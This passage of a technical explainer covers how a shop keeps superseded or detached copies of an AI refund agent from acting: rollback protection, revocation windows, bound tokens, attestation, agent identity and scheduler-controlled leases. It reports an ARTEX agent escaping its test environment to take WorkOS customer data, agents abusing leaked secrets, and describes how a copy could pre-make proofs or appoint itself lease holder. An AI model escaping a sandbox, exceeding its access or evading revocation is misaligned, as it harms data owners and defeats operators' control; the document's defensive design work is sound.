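Active Directory has a similar check. When a controller sends a number that another has already acknowledged under the same identity, Windows records an error and pauses the sending controller's logon service, so that users can't change passwords there. But this check runs only when the two controllers exchange changes. In Microsoft's example, the restored controller went from 100 back up to 250 before the next exchange. If it had kept its old identity, the check would have missed the reused numbers, because the controller was already past its old maximum of 200. A gateway that handles every request would detect the first reused number.

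### When the record itself goes back

The gateway's records can also be rolled back. If the shop restores the gateway's database from last night's backup, approvals that instances used this morning become usable again, and the request numbers return to last night's values. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a snapshot restore and nobody could revoke it. Xu and colleagues assume that CapLease's ledger is never rolled back, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

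*Rollback protection* keeps a counter where a restore can't change it, such as on a security chip or a group of other machines. Each time the gateway saves its records, it raises the counter and stores the new value with them. When it next starts, it compares the two. If the counter is at 5,000 but the records contain 4,200, the records are old and the gateway must not accept requests yet. The shop can then compare its records with the payment company's list, mark the missing refunds as paid and raise every epoch past any value it may have lost.

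A gateway has to compare its records with the shared counter at each save as well as at each start. Otherwise, if a gateway is cloned while running, both copies could continue from 5,000. If each copy must raise the counter from the value in its own records, the first to save moves it to 5,001 and the second fails because its records still show 5,000.

Designs such as Memoir and ROTE protect programs running in a protected area of a processor from rollback. Zheng and colleagues point out that these designs assume deterministic programs, which give the same result whenever they run again from the same state and input. If the machine fails while saving, a deterministic program can recover the lost state by repeating its last step, but an agent may do something different when it repeats the step. The gateway's record-keeping is ordinary code, so the shop can protect those records from rollback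 and still let its agents return to earlier checkpoints.

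## How quickly does revoking a credential stop a copy that holds it?

Suppose the shop has no gateway yet, and instance A has its own credential for the payment company. The shop has given the refund job to B, but the company will accept A's requests until the shop revokes the credential and the revocation takes effect. The *revocation window* is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the moment every service refuses it. It can last from less than a second to many hours, depending mostly on how the services check the credential.

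### Five kinds of credential

A *static API key* is a fixed string, usually without an expiry date, that a service gives a customer and looks up in its own records. An *opaque token* is a random string that contains no information, so the service that receives it has to check with the issuer whether it is valid and what it permits. A *self-contained token* includes the permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, which a service can verify without contacting the issuer.

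A program presents an *access token* to a service, and the token may be opaque or self-contained. A *refresh token* lasts longer, and the program exchanges it with the issuer for new access tokens. A *browser session* usually depends on a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser after a user logs in.

| Credential | Who has to learn of the revocation | What still works meanwhile |
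|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The service that issued it | The key, on any of the service's servers that don't have the change yet |
| Opaque token | The issuer | The token, at services that saved an earlier answer from the issuer |
| Self-contained token | Every service that accepts it | The token, until it expires |
| Refresh token | The issuer | Access tokens that the instance has already obtained |
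| Browser session | Each website where the user is logged in | Sessions at the other websites |

A static key can have the shortest window between revocation and loss of access because the same company keeps the key's record and checks it. But if nobody revokes the key, it may work for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in such figures.

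Self-contained tokens expire on their own, but revoking one early requires the revocation to reach every service that accepts it. Some services also require proof that the caller has a particular private key. This makes a stolen token harder to use, but it doesn't stop an instance that has the key any sooner.

### Withdrawing an OAuth token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An *authorization server* issues the tokens. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, define how a program can have a token withdrawn:

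1. The program sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address, together with its own login details.
2. The server checks the login details and confirms that it issued the token to this program.
3. The server invalidates the token. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate related tokens.

Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can revoke both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same authorization. If it can't revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token stops A from getting a new access token, but A can still use the one it has. Revoking only A's access token may be less effective, because the server may leave the refresh token valid, and A can exchange it for another access token.

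A may still have access after the server reports success, because the server sends the same success code whether it has revoked a token or the token was already invalid. Many servers issue a new refresh token each time a program uses the old one. If A has refreshed since the shop last saved A's token, the shop may submit the old token and get a success code while A's new one still works. With a detached copy, the shop may have no record of the current token. It should then withdraw the whole authorization in the account's settings, if the service allows this, because that doesn't require the token.

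Lodderstedt and colleagues describe invalidation as immediate, but they allow for a delay when only some servers have received notice of it. If the authorization server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client requesting revocation must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

#### Asking the issuer

A companion standard, RFC 7662, defines *token introspection*, in which a service sends a token it has received to the authorization server. The server replies whether the token is active, often adding the token's permissions and expiry time. If the payment company does this for every request, it refuses A's first request after the revocation.

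Checking every request takes time and puts load on the authorization server, so many services save the answer for a while. If the payment company saves answers for 60 seconds, A may keep its access for up to 60 seconds after the revocation. When the company can't reach the authorization server, it can either refuse all requests, including B's, or rely on the server's last answer and risk accepting A's.

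#### Notifying the services

The issuer can also notify services when something changes. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that revoking self-contained tokens immediately would need servers to communicate in a way that no standard yet covered. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for login systems, has since published two standards for this. Its Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as the end of a session or a change to a credential.

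Suppose the shop ends A's session with its identity provider, the company that manages the shop's logins. The provider sends a "session revoked" event to the payment company, which ends A's session there too. This works only if the payment company receives events from that provider and acts on them. The standards define the messages, but each service decides how to respond. If an event gets lost, A keeps its access until the token expires, so tokens still need short lifetimes.

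### Counting the calls

For a token that stops working only when it expires, the number of calls possible after revocation is at most

call rate × remaining lifetime.

A copy that makes ten calls a second can make up to 10 × 300 = 3,000 calls with a token that has five minutes left. For other methods, the limit is the call rate multiplied by the time until the service stops accepting the credential. If a service saves the issuer's answer about whether a credential is valid for 60 seconds, the copy can make up to 600 calls.

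Large providers have set lifetimes much longer than five minutes. In 2025, Google Cloud's access tokens lasted an hour by default, long enough for 36,000 calls at ten a second. Access tokens from Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, lasted 60 to 90 minutes by default. Temporary credentials for a role in AWS, Amazon's cloud, lasted an hour by default, and customers could extend them to 12 hours.

Entra ID also had a system for notifying some services when, for example, an administrator disabled an account. Microsoft allowed up to 15 minutes for the notice to take effect, long enough for a copy to make 9,000 calls at the same rate. Tokens for programs and services that supported the system could also last longer, up to 28 hours. The system stops a copy sooner when the notice arrives, but if a service misses the notice, the copy could make about a million calls before its token expires.

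AWS administrators can't recall temporary credentials, but they can add a rule that refuses any issued before a chosen time. The rule works like an epoch check that uses a time instead of a number. It stops A's old credentials, and B's too if B got them before that time. B then has to get new ones, and the shop must make sure that A can't.

An agent that waits for its model to reply before each call may be much slower than ten calls a second. It could make only about 110 calls in five minutes at the median reply time Sreenivasa measured. But an agent can write a script that makes calls without waiting for the model.

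The call count matters most for bulk actions, such as deleting records or copying customer data. But sending the duplicate €400 refund takes A only one call, so even a one-second window can be too long. Revocation therefore can't replace epoch checks and idempotency keys when the shop hands a job to a new instance.

### Parakhin's simulation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses a simulation to compare four ways to limit an agent after its credential is no longer valid. In the main test, one agent makes 100 calls per tick (the simulation's unit of time), and the issuing authority revokes the agent's credential at tick 0.

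| Method | When the agent loses access | Calculation | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | After 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Check-on-use | At its next check, with checks 23 ticks apart | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice | When the notice arrives, after 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Call budget | After 50 calls, when it must renew the credential | 50 | 50 |

These figures come from one author's simulation, which didn't involve a real service or a language model. The simulated agent calls at a constant rate and nothing is random, so all ten runs gave the same results. Those results confirm that the program follows the formulas, but they don't show how fast real agents work or how long real notices take.

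The result for check-on-use also depends on two choices. The credential is checked only every 23 ticks, although the name suggests a check on every call. The calculation also allows one tick for network delay, but the scenario's settings give a delay of five. With five ticks, the same formula gives 2,800 calls. A service that asked the issuer about every call would let through far fewer.

The call budget, one of the four methods, limits how many calls an agent can make after revocation, however fast it makes them. The agent receives a credential for 50 calls and must renew it before making more. If the authority has revoked the credential, it refuses the renewal. In Parakhin's calculation, a budget of 50 calls delays 2% of calls for renewal, and a budget of 10 delays 10%.

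The budget's advantage largely disappears when agents are slow. In a second test, agents in a delegation chain had a 50% chance of acting at each tick, and the authority revoked their access 20 ticks before it expired. Expiry alone allowed an average of 29.9 unauthorised calls, slightly fewer than the 32.3 allowed under a budget of 60. Immediate notice allowed 14.9. Parakhin recommends against credentials limited only by time for agents that make more than about ten calls a second.

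A budget alone also has no time limit. A detached copy with 50 unused calls could make them a month later, so the shop should give the credential an expiry time as well. The copy can then make no more calls than the remaining budget or the call rate multiplied by the remaining lifetime, whichever is smaller.

Neither limit controls what the calls do. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls that fit within the budget. Fifty refunds of €400 would cost the shop €20,000. Limiting the refund agent to one refund for one order, or to a set amount in euros, would make more sense. Revocation also can't remove information the agent has already read.

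### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's model, the agent keeps its own count and asks for a renewal when it runs out of calls. This fails if the shop clones the agent, because each clone gets its own copy of the counter. If *m* copies each have a budget of *n* calls, together they can make

*m* × *n* calls.

If four clones each have a budget of 50 calls, they can make 200 calls in total. If the shop cloned the original after it had used 20 calls, each clone would have 30 left, or 120 in total. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint causes a similar problem, because it can also restore the earlier count. Someone who controls a copy can also change the program so that it ignores the limit.

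The service or the gateway therefore has to keep the count:

```
handle(call):                      # at the service or gateway
    in one transaction:
        if remaining[call.credential] == 0:
            refuse
        remaining[call.credential] = remaining[call.credential] - 1
    carry out or forward the call
```

All clones that present the same credential now share its 50 calls. The authority must also renew the credential only for the current holder. Otherwise, each clone could request a new credential once the shared calls run out.

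Sharing a count is harder when the shop has several gateways that may lose contact with each other. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that if disconnected parts of a system are all free to spend the same unit of a budget, two of them may both spend it. The shop can divide the budget in advance, for example by giving each of two gateways 25 calls. A gateway that runs out must wait until it can safely get more from the other.

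Taking back an unused budget can also lead to overspending. Zhu and Wang give an example with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controller declares A dead and returns A's share to the common budget. B spends that share too, and then A's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

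Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is reliable proof of whether the service carried it out. If nobody can find out what happened, the system may permanently write off that part of the budget but can't reuse it. Their proofs assume that every protected call goes through a gateway that enforces the rules.

### Before anyone revokes the credential

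The revocation window starts when someone decides to revoke a credential, but the total exposure also includes the time it takes to notice the misuse and decide what to do. If noticing takes half an hour, a copy that makes ten calls a second will have made 18,000 calls by then.

A recent attack shows that there may be little time to revoke an exposed credential before agents use it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a program in which AI agents carry out security tests, to search GitHub for secrets belonging to OAuth applications. Their agents then used these applications to act inside the victims' organisations.

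In one case, an agent found an application's secret in public code and logged in to Entra ID as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. Help Net Security adds that some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version and the same secrets.

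Reports differ on whether this agent used ARTEX. Help Net Security describes the case as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general. The five minutes start with the agent's search, so they don't measure how soon after the leak the attack began.

Even a quick response might not have stopped the agent completely. If the victim had revoked the application's secret after five minutes, an access token the agent had already obtained could have kept working until it expired. The agent was also taking data from a store of other secrets. Revoking the application's access doesn't cancel those secrets, so the victim would have had to replace every one the agent might have read.

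Removing a leaked secret from the code doesn't revoke it. Help Net Security describes a test in which GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave the repository to an agent running on ARTEX. The agent found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated. One was a key that a developer had removed in the next commit, but it was still in the repository's history. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show whether it could have exploited them.

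Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a researcher was running security benchmarks with ARTEX when the agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from an internal application at WorkOS, a developer tools company. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been late to detect the agent's requests. It later replaced the credentials for connected services and blocked internet access to its internal tools.

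When the scheduler replaces instance A of the refund agent, it can automatically start revoking A's credential, so the shop doesn't have to wait for signs of misuse. This removes the detection delay for superseded instances, but not for a stolen copy that the shop doesn't know about.

### Credentials that survive a revocation

#### Shared keys

Revoking a key that A and B share also stops B, and may stop other programs that depend on it. An operator who doesn't know which programs use the key may hesitate to revoke it. Help Net Security recommends finding these programs before replacing a key. It is better to do this before an incident. Giving each instance its own credential is better still, because the shop can then revoke A's without affecting B or other programs.

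#### Credentials the agent created

An agent with broad access may be able to create more credentials. If A can manage the shop's account at the payment company, it may have created a second API key or added another user, and revoking the original key doesn't necessarily cancel these. Even an ordinary login can create credentials that still work after the original key is gone. On Google Cloud, a program can use the key of a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) to obtain access tokens. Deleting the key doesn't cancel tokens the program already has, so the administrator has to disable the whole account to stop them.

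After replacing a credential, the operator should check the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions, as Help Net Security advises. The shop can avoid most of this work by not letting the refund agent create credentials, since sending refunds doesn't require it.

#### A revocation button that leaves tokens working

*Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a single emergency button for administrators of Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software. The button revokes existing OAuth access and refresh tokens throughout an organisation, and the affected programs stop working until users authorise them again. The revocation runs in the background, so some tokens may still work just after an administrator clicks the button.

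The control leaves several other credentials in place:

- personal API tokens
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens that Buildkite issued without refresh tokens
- the "agent tokens" that connect build machines to Buildkite, which have nothing to do with AI agents

It also doesn't affect authorisations that users grant after confirming the revocation. An instance that can use a logged-in browser might therefore authorise a program again and receive a new token. To stop that instance, an administrator also has to end its browser session and revoke its other tokens. Buildkite lists these exceptions, and operators should look for a similar list for every service their agents use.

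#### Delegation chains

Agents increasingly pass part of their access to other agents. Attenuating Authorization Tokens, a proposed format for this, let the holder of a token create a narrower one without contacting the original issuer. Suppose agent A has a token that allows refunds of up to €500 and lasts an hour. A can create a token that lets a helper agent refund up to €400 on one order and lasts 30 minutes. The payment service checks the signatures along the chain of tokens and confirms that each token is no broader than the one before it.

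The service can do all this offline, and the issuer may not know that the helper's token exists. If the shop revokes A's token, a service that relies only on signatures will still accept the helper's. A list of revoked tokens can solve this, but only if the service keeps the list up to date and checks every token in the chain against it. If the service checks only the helper's token, it will miss that A's was revoked.

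A token in AIP, a protocol for agent identity, can include a spending limit that each agent may lower when it delegates. Zhu and Wang point out that this limit applies to each token separately. If A gives two helpers tokens for €400 each, they can spend €800 between them unless something else tracks the total. Transaction Tokens for Agents, a draft internet standard, carries information about the user and the acting agent through a chain of calls. This could help a service identify requests that began with A, but the service would still need to be told that A had lost its authority.

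A 2025 OpenID Foundation paper, quoted by Parakhin, calls revocation "largely unsolved" for delegation chains that agents extend offline, because a service can't learn of a new revocation without some contact with the issuer or someone the issuer has told. The shop can require the service to check the whole chain online before paying a refund. Where that isn't possible, the shop can give A's original token a short lifetime and require every derived token to expire no later than A's. If A's token has five minutes left when the shop revokes it, the helper's token can work for at most five more minutes, however many agents A has passed its access to.

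## Can a credential be tied to one instance so that a copy cannot use it?

An ordinary access token works for anyone who sends it, but a *sender-constrained credential* works only if the sender also proves that it has a particular private key. The sender does this by signing data with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. If the shop gives each instance its own key, a token that leaks from instance A is useless by itself. But a copy that also has A's key, or can get data signed with it, passes the same check.

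### Tokens bound to a certificate

TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". Normally only the website proves its identity. In *mutual TLS*, the visitor also presents a certificate, a file containing its public key, and proves that it has the private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, also known as RFC 8705, use this to bind a token to one certificate:

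1. A connects to the authorization server with its certificate and signs data from the opening exchange with its private key.
2. The server issues an access token that contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the certificate. If the token is opaque, the server gives the hash to any service that asks about the token.
3. A connects to the payment company with the same certificate, proves again that it has the key, and sends the token.
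4. The company hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the token's hash. If they differ, it refuses the request.

Each opening exchange contains new random values, so an attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection.

The payment company only needs to check that the certificate matches, not who issued it. Each instance can therefore make its own certificate, and A and B don't have to share one. But a company that compares only hashes may never learn that the shop has revoked A's certificate, so to stop A, the shop also has to revoke the token.

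Many services decrypt traffic on a separate machine in front of the application. That machine has to pass the certificate details to the application, and RFC 8705 doesn't define how. If the application reads them from a field that callers can fill in, a copy can enter A's details. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that this lets an agent choose its own identity, and bases access decisions only on the identity that the connection proved.

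### Tokens bound by DPoP

DPoP puts the proof in the request, so it works without mutual TLS. In the method that Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define, A first proves to the authorization server that it has a key, and the server binds the token to that key. A then attaches a new proof to every request. The proof contains A's public key and a signature over:

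- the request's method (such as GET or POST) and web address
- the time when A made the proof
- a unique identifier for the proof
- a hash of the access token
- a recent value from the server, or *nonce*, if the server has supplied one

The payment company checks the signature and compares the method, address, token hash and any nonce with the request it received. It also checks that the proof is recent and that the public key is the one the authorization server bound the token to. If any check fails, the company refuses the request.

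The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount. Requests for a €400 refund and a €4,000 refund use the same address and method, so the same proof is valid for both. An attacker who obtained A's token and an unused proof could attach them to a request for a larger refund. TLS normally protects requests from such changes in transit, and a service can also require a signature that covers more of the request.

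#### Limiting replay

Someone who copies a proof could try to use it again. Services can limit this in three ways:

| Check | What it prevents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a proof only for seconds or minutes | Use of an old proof | The proof still works until the time is up |
| Save each proof's identifier and refuse repeats | A second use of the same proof | Servers that share an address also need shared records |
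| Require a recent nonce | Use of proofs made far in advance | The program may need an extra exchange to get the nonce |

The nonce matters because a program can put a false time in a proof. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes future-dated proofs on a bank computer, then uses them on a machine that doesn't have the key. A could do the same before the shop shuts it down. Without nonces, the prepared proofs work until the access token expires, because each one contains that token's hash.

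A proof's identifier can't replace an idempotency key. If A and B both send the €400 refund, each attaches its own valid proof with a different identifier, and the company pays twice. A retry also needs a new proof, so a gateway that resends a saved refund has to sign one.

### Four copies of the refund agent

Software usually keeps a private key in a file or in memory, so a snapshot copies the key too. A hardware security module, or the security chip in many computers, can generate a key and never release it. The program sends data to the device and gets back a signature. An *enclave*, a protected area of a processor, can also hide a key from the other programs on the machine.

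Suppose the authorization server has bound A's token to A's key, by either method. The payment company would respond to four copies as follows:

| Copy | How it could arise | Can it sign with A's key? | Payment company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the token | A shows its token in a chat window | No | Refuses |
| Has the token and a software key | Someone starts a second sandbox from A's snapshot | Yes | Pays |
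| Runs on another machine, while the key stays in A's hardware | Someone copies A's files and memory | No | Refuses |
| Still runs on the original machine | The scheduler replaces A, which was only slow | Yes | Pays |

The two refusals depend on the copy having no other way to get a proof or a token. The hardware keeps the key on A's machine, but a copy on another machine could have a process on A's machine request signatures for it. Fett and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run code on the original machine can make new proofs for as long as that machine is online, and use them from anywhere.

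A copy can also use a refresh token to get around the binding. When a program has its own login at the authorization server, DPoP doesn't bind its refresh tokens to its key, because the login already protects them. If a copy has A's refresh token and a password-style login from the same settings file, it can make a new key pair and request an access token bound to the new key. Programs without a login don't have this problem, because the server must bind their refresh tokens to the DPoP key.

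A virtual machine's security chip may be software, with its keys stored in a file on the host. A snapshot that includes this file also copies the keys, even though they appear to the program inside the virtual machine to be in hardware.

No form of binding stops the copy on the original machine from using the token, because that copy is A itself, the instance to which the server issued the token, and the chip still signs for it. If the shop starts B on the same machine and lets it use the same key, the payment company can't tell A's requests from B's.

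### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets a machine prove to a remote verifier what software it is running. The verifier sends a random value, and the machine's security hardware signs that value together with a *measurement*, a fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved measurements. The random value prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.

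The shop's authorization server could require this before it issues a token. It could also require evidence that the agent's key is in hardware before it binds a token to that key. This would rule out the copy with a software key, because A would never have had a key that someone could copy.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a design of this kind for agents. It ties each short-lived action token to an enclave's measurement, so that another process on a compromised machine can't reuse the token. But two enclaves running the same program have the same measurement, so the measurement alone can't distinguish an instance from its copy. A superseded instance also passes attestation, because it is still running the approved software.

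### One identity for several instances

SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs an identity without storing a password or key in them beforehand. Its main implementation, SPIRE, has a central server and a helper program on each machine. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes two stages of attestation. First, the helper proves the machine's identity to the server, using a security chip, a document from the cloud provider or a secret from installation. Then, when the refund agent requests an identity, the helper checks with the operating system or Kubernetes what kind of process is making the request.

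According to Otsuka and colleagues, SPIRE can check a process's user account and Kubernetes service account, the fingerprint of its software image, and details of its cloud machine. If these match a registered identity, SPIRE issues a short-lived identity document, typically a certificate. A different program on the same machine can't get the refund agent's identity just by asking for it.

But A and B are the same program. If the shop starts both from one image under one service account, both match the registration for "refund-agent" and receive the same name. Operators often want this, since a rule such as "refund agents may call the payment service" should apply to every instance. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* goes further and derives an agent's identifier from its class and the customer it serves, because a separate record for each customer and class pair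 would add no information.

The gateway compares the caller with the current holder of the job, so it is weaker when instances share an identity. If both instances connect as "refund-agent", A passes that comparison, and only the epoch can block it. If A obtains or guesses epoch 8, the gateway forwards A's refund.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a separate service account for every agent. This distinguishes the refund agent from the shop's other agents, but it doesn't distinguish between two instances of the refund agent that share an account. To tell them apart, the shop would have to register each instance separately or identify it by its key. RFC 8705 already allows each instance to make its own certificate. The scheduler can record the hash of B's certificate when it gives B the job. The gateway can then compare that hash with the hash of the certificate used on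 the connection, although a clone that has B's software key would still pass this check.

#### What a short lifetime adds

In the *Five Primitives* design, credentials last only minutes, and the platform revokes one by not reissuing it. If a credential lasts five minutes and someone copies it along with its software key, the copy can act for at most five minutes before it has to pass attestation again. It will fail if it is on a machine the shop hasn't registered.

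Expiry also helps when the Kubernetes machine loses its connection to the shop but can still reach the payment company. The SPIRE helper on that machine can't get a new certificate from the server, so A loses its access when the old one expires. While the connection works, though, SPIRE will keep renewing A's identity for as long as A matches the registration. Deleting a shared "refund-agent" registration to stop A would also stop B.

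*Federating Trust Perimeters* notes that SPIFFE handles only authentication, which proves who is calling. A separate system must decide what the caller may do. For the refund agent, that system must also check whether the instance is still assigned the job.

### Identifiers for each instance

In 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* proposed giving every instance its own identifier, linked to information such as the instance's past incidents and the instances it came from. Each identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. The paper's main purpose was accountability, for example helping a service report a malfunctioning agent to the company that runs it.

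The proposal covers *instance spoofing*, in which an attacker uses one instance's genuine ID for another instance. To prevent this, the ID has to be verifiably tied to the instance's output. A plain string in a request wouldn't be enough, since any copy could repeat it.

The paper tentatively suggests that an instance reloaded from a saved state should keep its ID, because its history may help explain its behaviour. If a conversation splits into two branches, each should get a new ID with a link to the original. Keeping the ID after a restore helps with investigating incidents, but it makes the ID an unsafe test of authority, because a restored refund agent could pass for the instance that had the job before the restore. The shop can keep one lasting ID for its records and issue a new epoch after every restore.

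A company also can't assign IDs to copies it doesn't know about. The paper acknowledges that companies running AI systems may be unable to detect every new instance, and that users who run their own agents would need another way to get IDs.

By 2025, agents often had no identifier more specific than a client ID, the name under which a program registers with an authorization server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a weakness in registration under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Any program could register itself and receive a client ID, with no link to a real developer or organisation. Blocking a copy's client ID would do little if the copy could register again.

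South expects that most businesses will first extend the accounts they already use for programs, adding details such as the agent's model and version. These details would usually be the same for A and B. Another approach in the paper gives each instance a globally unique identifier and its own keys. That would distinguish A from B, but it would not establish which one is the current holder.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) observes that existing methods identify a workload, session, token or tool definition, but not each tool call. Its system authenticates every call against the person who most recently authorised the session. This makes it harder to insert an unauthorised call, but it may not distinguish between two instances working under the same manager's authorisation.

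### Standards, drafts and products

The methods for binding tokens are further along than the systems for naming agents:

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Certificate-bound tokens and DPoP | Published internet standards |
| SPIFFE | In production use, mostly inside one organisation's systems |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta's agent identity product | Commercial products in 2025, with limited ability to work together |
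| An agent record for SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts | Experimental draft in 2025 |
| AIMS and the WIMSE Dual-Identity Credential | Internet-Drafts in early 2026 |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Collecting comments in June 2026 |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, also publishes proposals it has not adopted, called Internet-Drafts. *AIP* (2026), which promotes a competing protocol, counts four drafts on agent identity from early 2026. AIMS combines SPIFFE and OAuth with WIMSE, the IETF's work on workload identity, but its section on authorization contained only a placeholder. The Dual-Identity Credential ties an agent's identity to its owner's. This could help a payment company identify who is responsible for A, but the owner's identity would not distinguish A from B, because both have the same owner.

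NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is a draft concept paper for a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. NIST concluded from the responses, in a later post, that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades.

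#### Which services accept bound tokens

FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for financial and other high-risk services, requires sender-constrained access tokens, using either mutual TLS or DPoP. A refund agent that moves money through a FAPI-protected bank interface would therefore need a key as well as a token.

Elsewhere, the shop has to check each service. Semicolony's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, an undated glossary and a weak source, reports that the login providers Auth0 and Okta support DPoP alongside bearer tokens. Auth0 and Okta customers can use DPoP to protect their own services, but this doesn't show that any particular payment or email company accepts it.

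*AIP* lists Stripe, Uber and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. Using SPIFFE internally doesn't mean that Stripe accepts identities issued by the shop's own SPIRE server. South explains that SPIFFE relies on control of the machines where the programs run, and an outside company can't inspect the shop's machines.

Fett and colleagues expect that a service that supports only bearer tokens would accept a DPoP token without any proof, because it would ignore the part of the token that identifies the key. A leaked token would then work for anyone, even though the shop's authorization server had bound it correctly. The shop can test for this by sending the service a harmless request with the token and no proof. If the service answers normally, the binding has no effect there.

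With such a service, the shop can still use bound credentials between its instances and its own gateway. South describes a gateway that checks an agent's detailed identity token and exchanges it for the simple API key that an older service expects. The gateway can require proof made with B's key before exchanging the token.

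## What can an unreachable copy with working credentials still do?

Suppose the shop can no longer log in to the cloud account where it ran instance A. The shop has given the refund job to B under epoch 8, but it can't message A, stop its process or delete its files. If A has a key to the payment company and the company checks only that key, A can do everything the key allows until the company stops accepting it.

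A may be able to do much more than send one refund. The same key might let it refund other orders, read customers' details or change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. A could also wait three weeks for a stuck tool to finish and then send the €400.

The shop can still ask the company to refuse the key, and any limits it placed on the key beforehand still apply. But if A can also reach the shop's own records of who has authority, it may be able to take the job back.

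### A copy that appoints itself

Many lock services let a program request a lock for itself. If the shop's lease service works this way, a detached copy that can still reach it can request a lease like any other client. A requests the refund job, the store raises the epoch to 9, and A becomes the current holder. Every service that checks epochs then accepts A and refuses B. If B's program responds by requesting the job again, it gets epoch 10, and the two instances can keep displacing each other.

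Because of how Kafka's producers are designed, a detached copy with working credentials could register again under its old name and shut out its replacement.

Only the scheduler should be able to appoint a lease holder, using a credential that no instance has. An instance may renew its lease, but a renewal must not raise the epoch and must fail once the scheduler has appointed another instance.

```
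take_over(caller, job, old_epoch, new_holder):   # in the durable store
    in one transaction:
        if caller is not the scheduler:
            refuse
        if epoch[job] != old_epoch:
            return the appointment already recorded
        epoch[job]  = old_epoch + 1
        holder[job] = new_holder
        save and return a signed statement of job, epoch and holder
```

The second check covers the case where two copies of the scheduler are running. Both may notice that A's lease under epoch 7 has expired, and one may try to appoint B while the other tries to appoint C. The first transaction raises the epoch to 8, so the second returns the existing appointment instead of making a new one. Zhu and Wang similarly allow each expired grant only one successor. They point out that if two authorities can each declare themselves current, exclusive ownership is already lost. The shop needs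 a single writer or a consensus system to prevent this.

To shut A out early, B sends epoch 8 to the payment service before it does anything else. If the service accepted any higher number, A could send 1,000,000, and the service would then refuse every legitimate holder until someone reset the counter. The service should therefore check that the scheduler signed the number. It should also check that the caller is the instance named in the signed statement, since A might otherwise copy B's statement.

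None of this helps if the copy has the scheduler's credential. The refund agent doesn't need it, but an agent that maintains the shop's servers may be able to edit the epoch database directly, regardless of what the take-over procedure allows.

### One refund on two sides of a broken network

Now suppose the network splits. A and one gateway are on one side, B and a second gateway are on the other, and both gateways can still reach the payment company. The shop has approved exactly one more refund, and neither gateway has it set aside. Zhu and Wang prove that the gateways can't both keep serving their own side and also guarantee that only one refund goes out:

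1. If only A asks for the refund, the first gateway has to decide from its own records. It must approve, or it has stopped serving its side.
2. If only B asks, the second gateway must approve for the same reason.
3. If both ask, the first gateway has exactly the information it had in the first case, and the second gateway has what it had in the second case. Both approve, and the company pays twice.

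The proof already assumes that neither gateway crashes or loses data, so more reliable gateway hardware doesn't help. Random choices don't help either, because any coin tosses that lead to approval in the first two cases can occur together in the third.

The shop might not notice the mistake when the network recovers. Each gateway had one refund left on record and changed it to zero, so their merged record also shows zero, just as it would after a single refund.

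The gateways can refuse all refunds until the network recovers, or the shop can decide in advance which side may make the refund. A detached copy may never reconnect, so the shop has to decide before losing contact with it.

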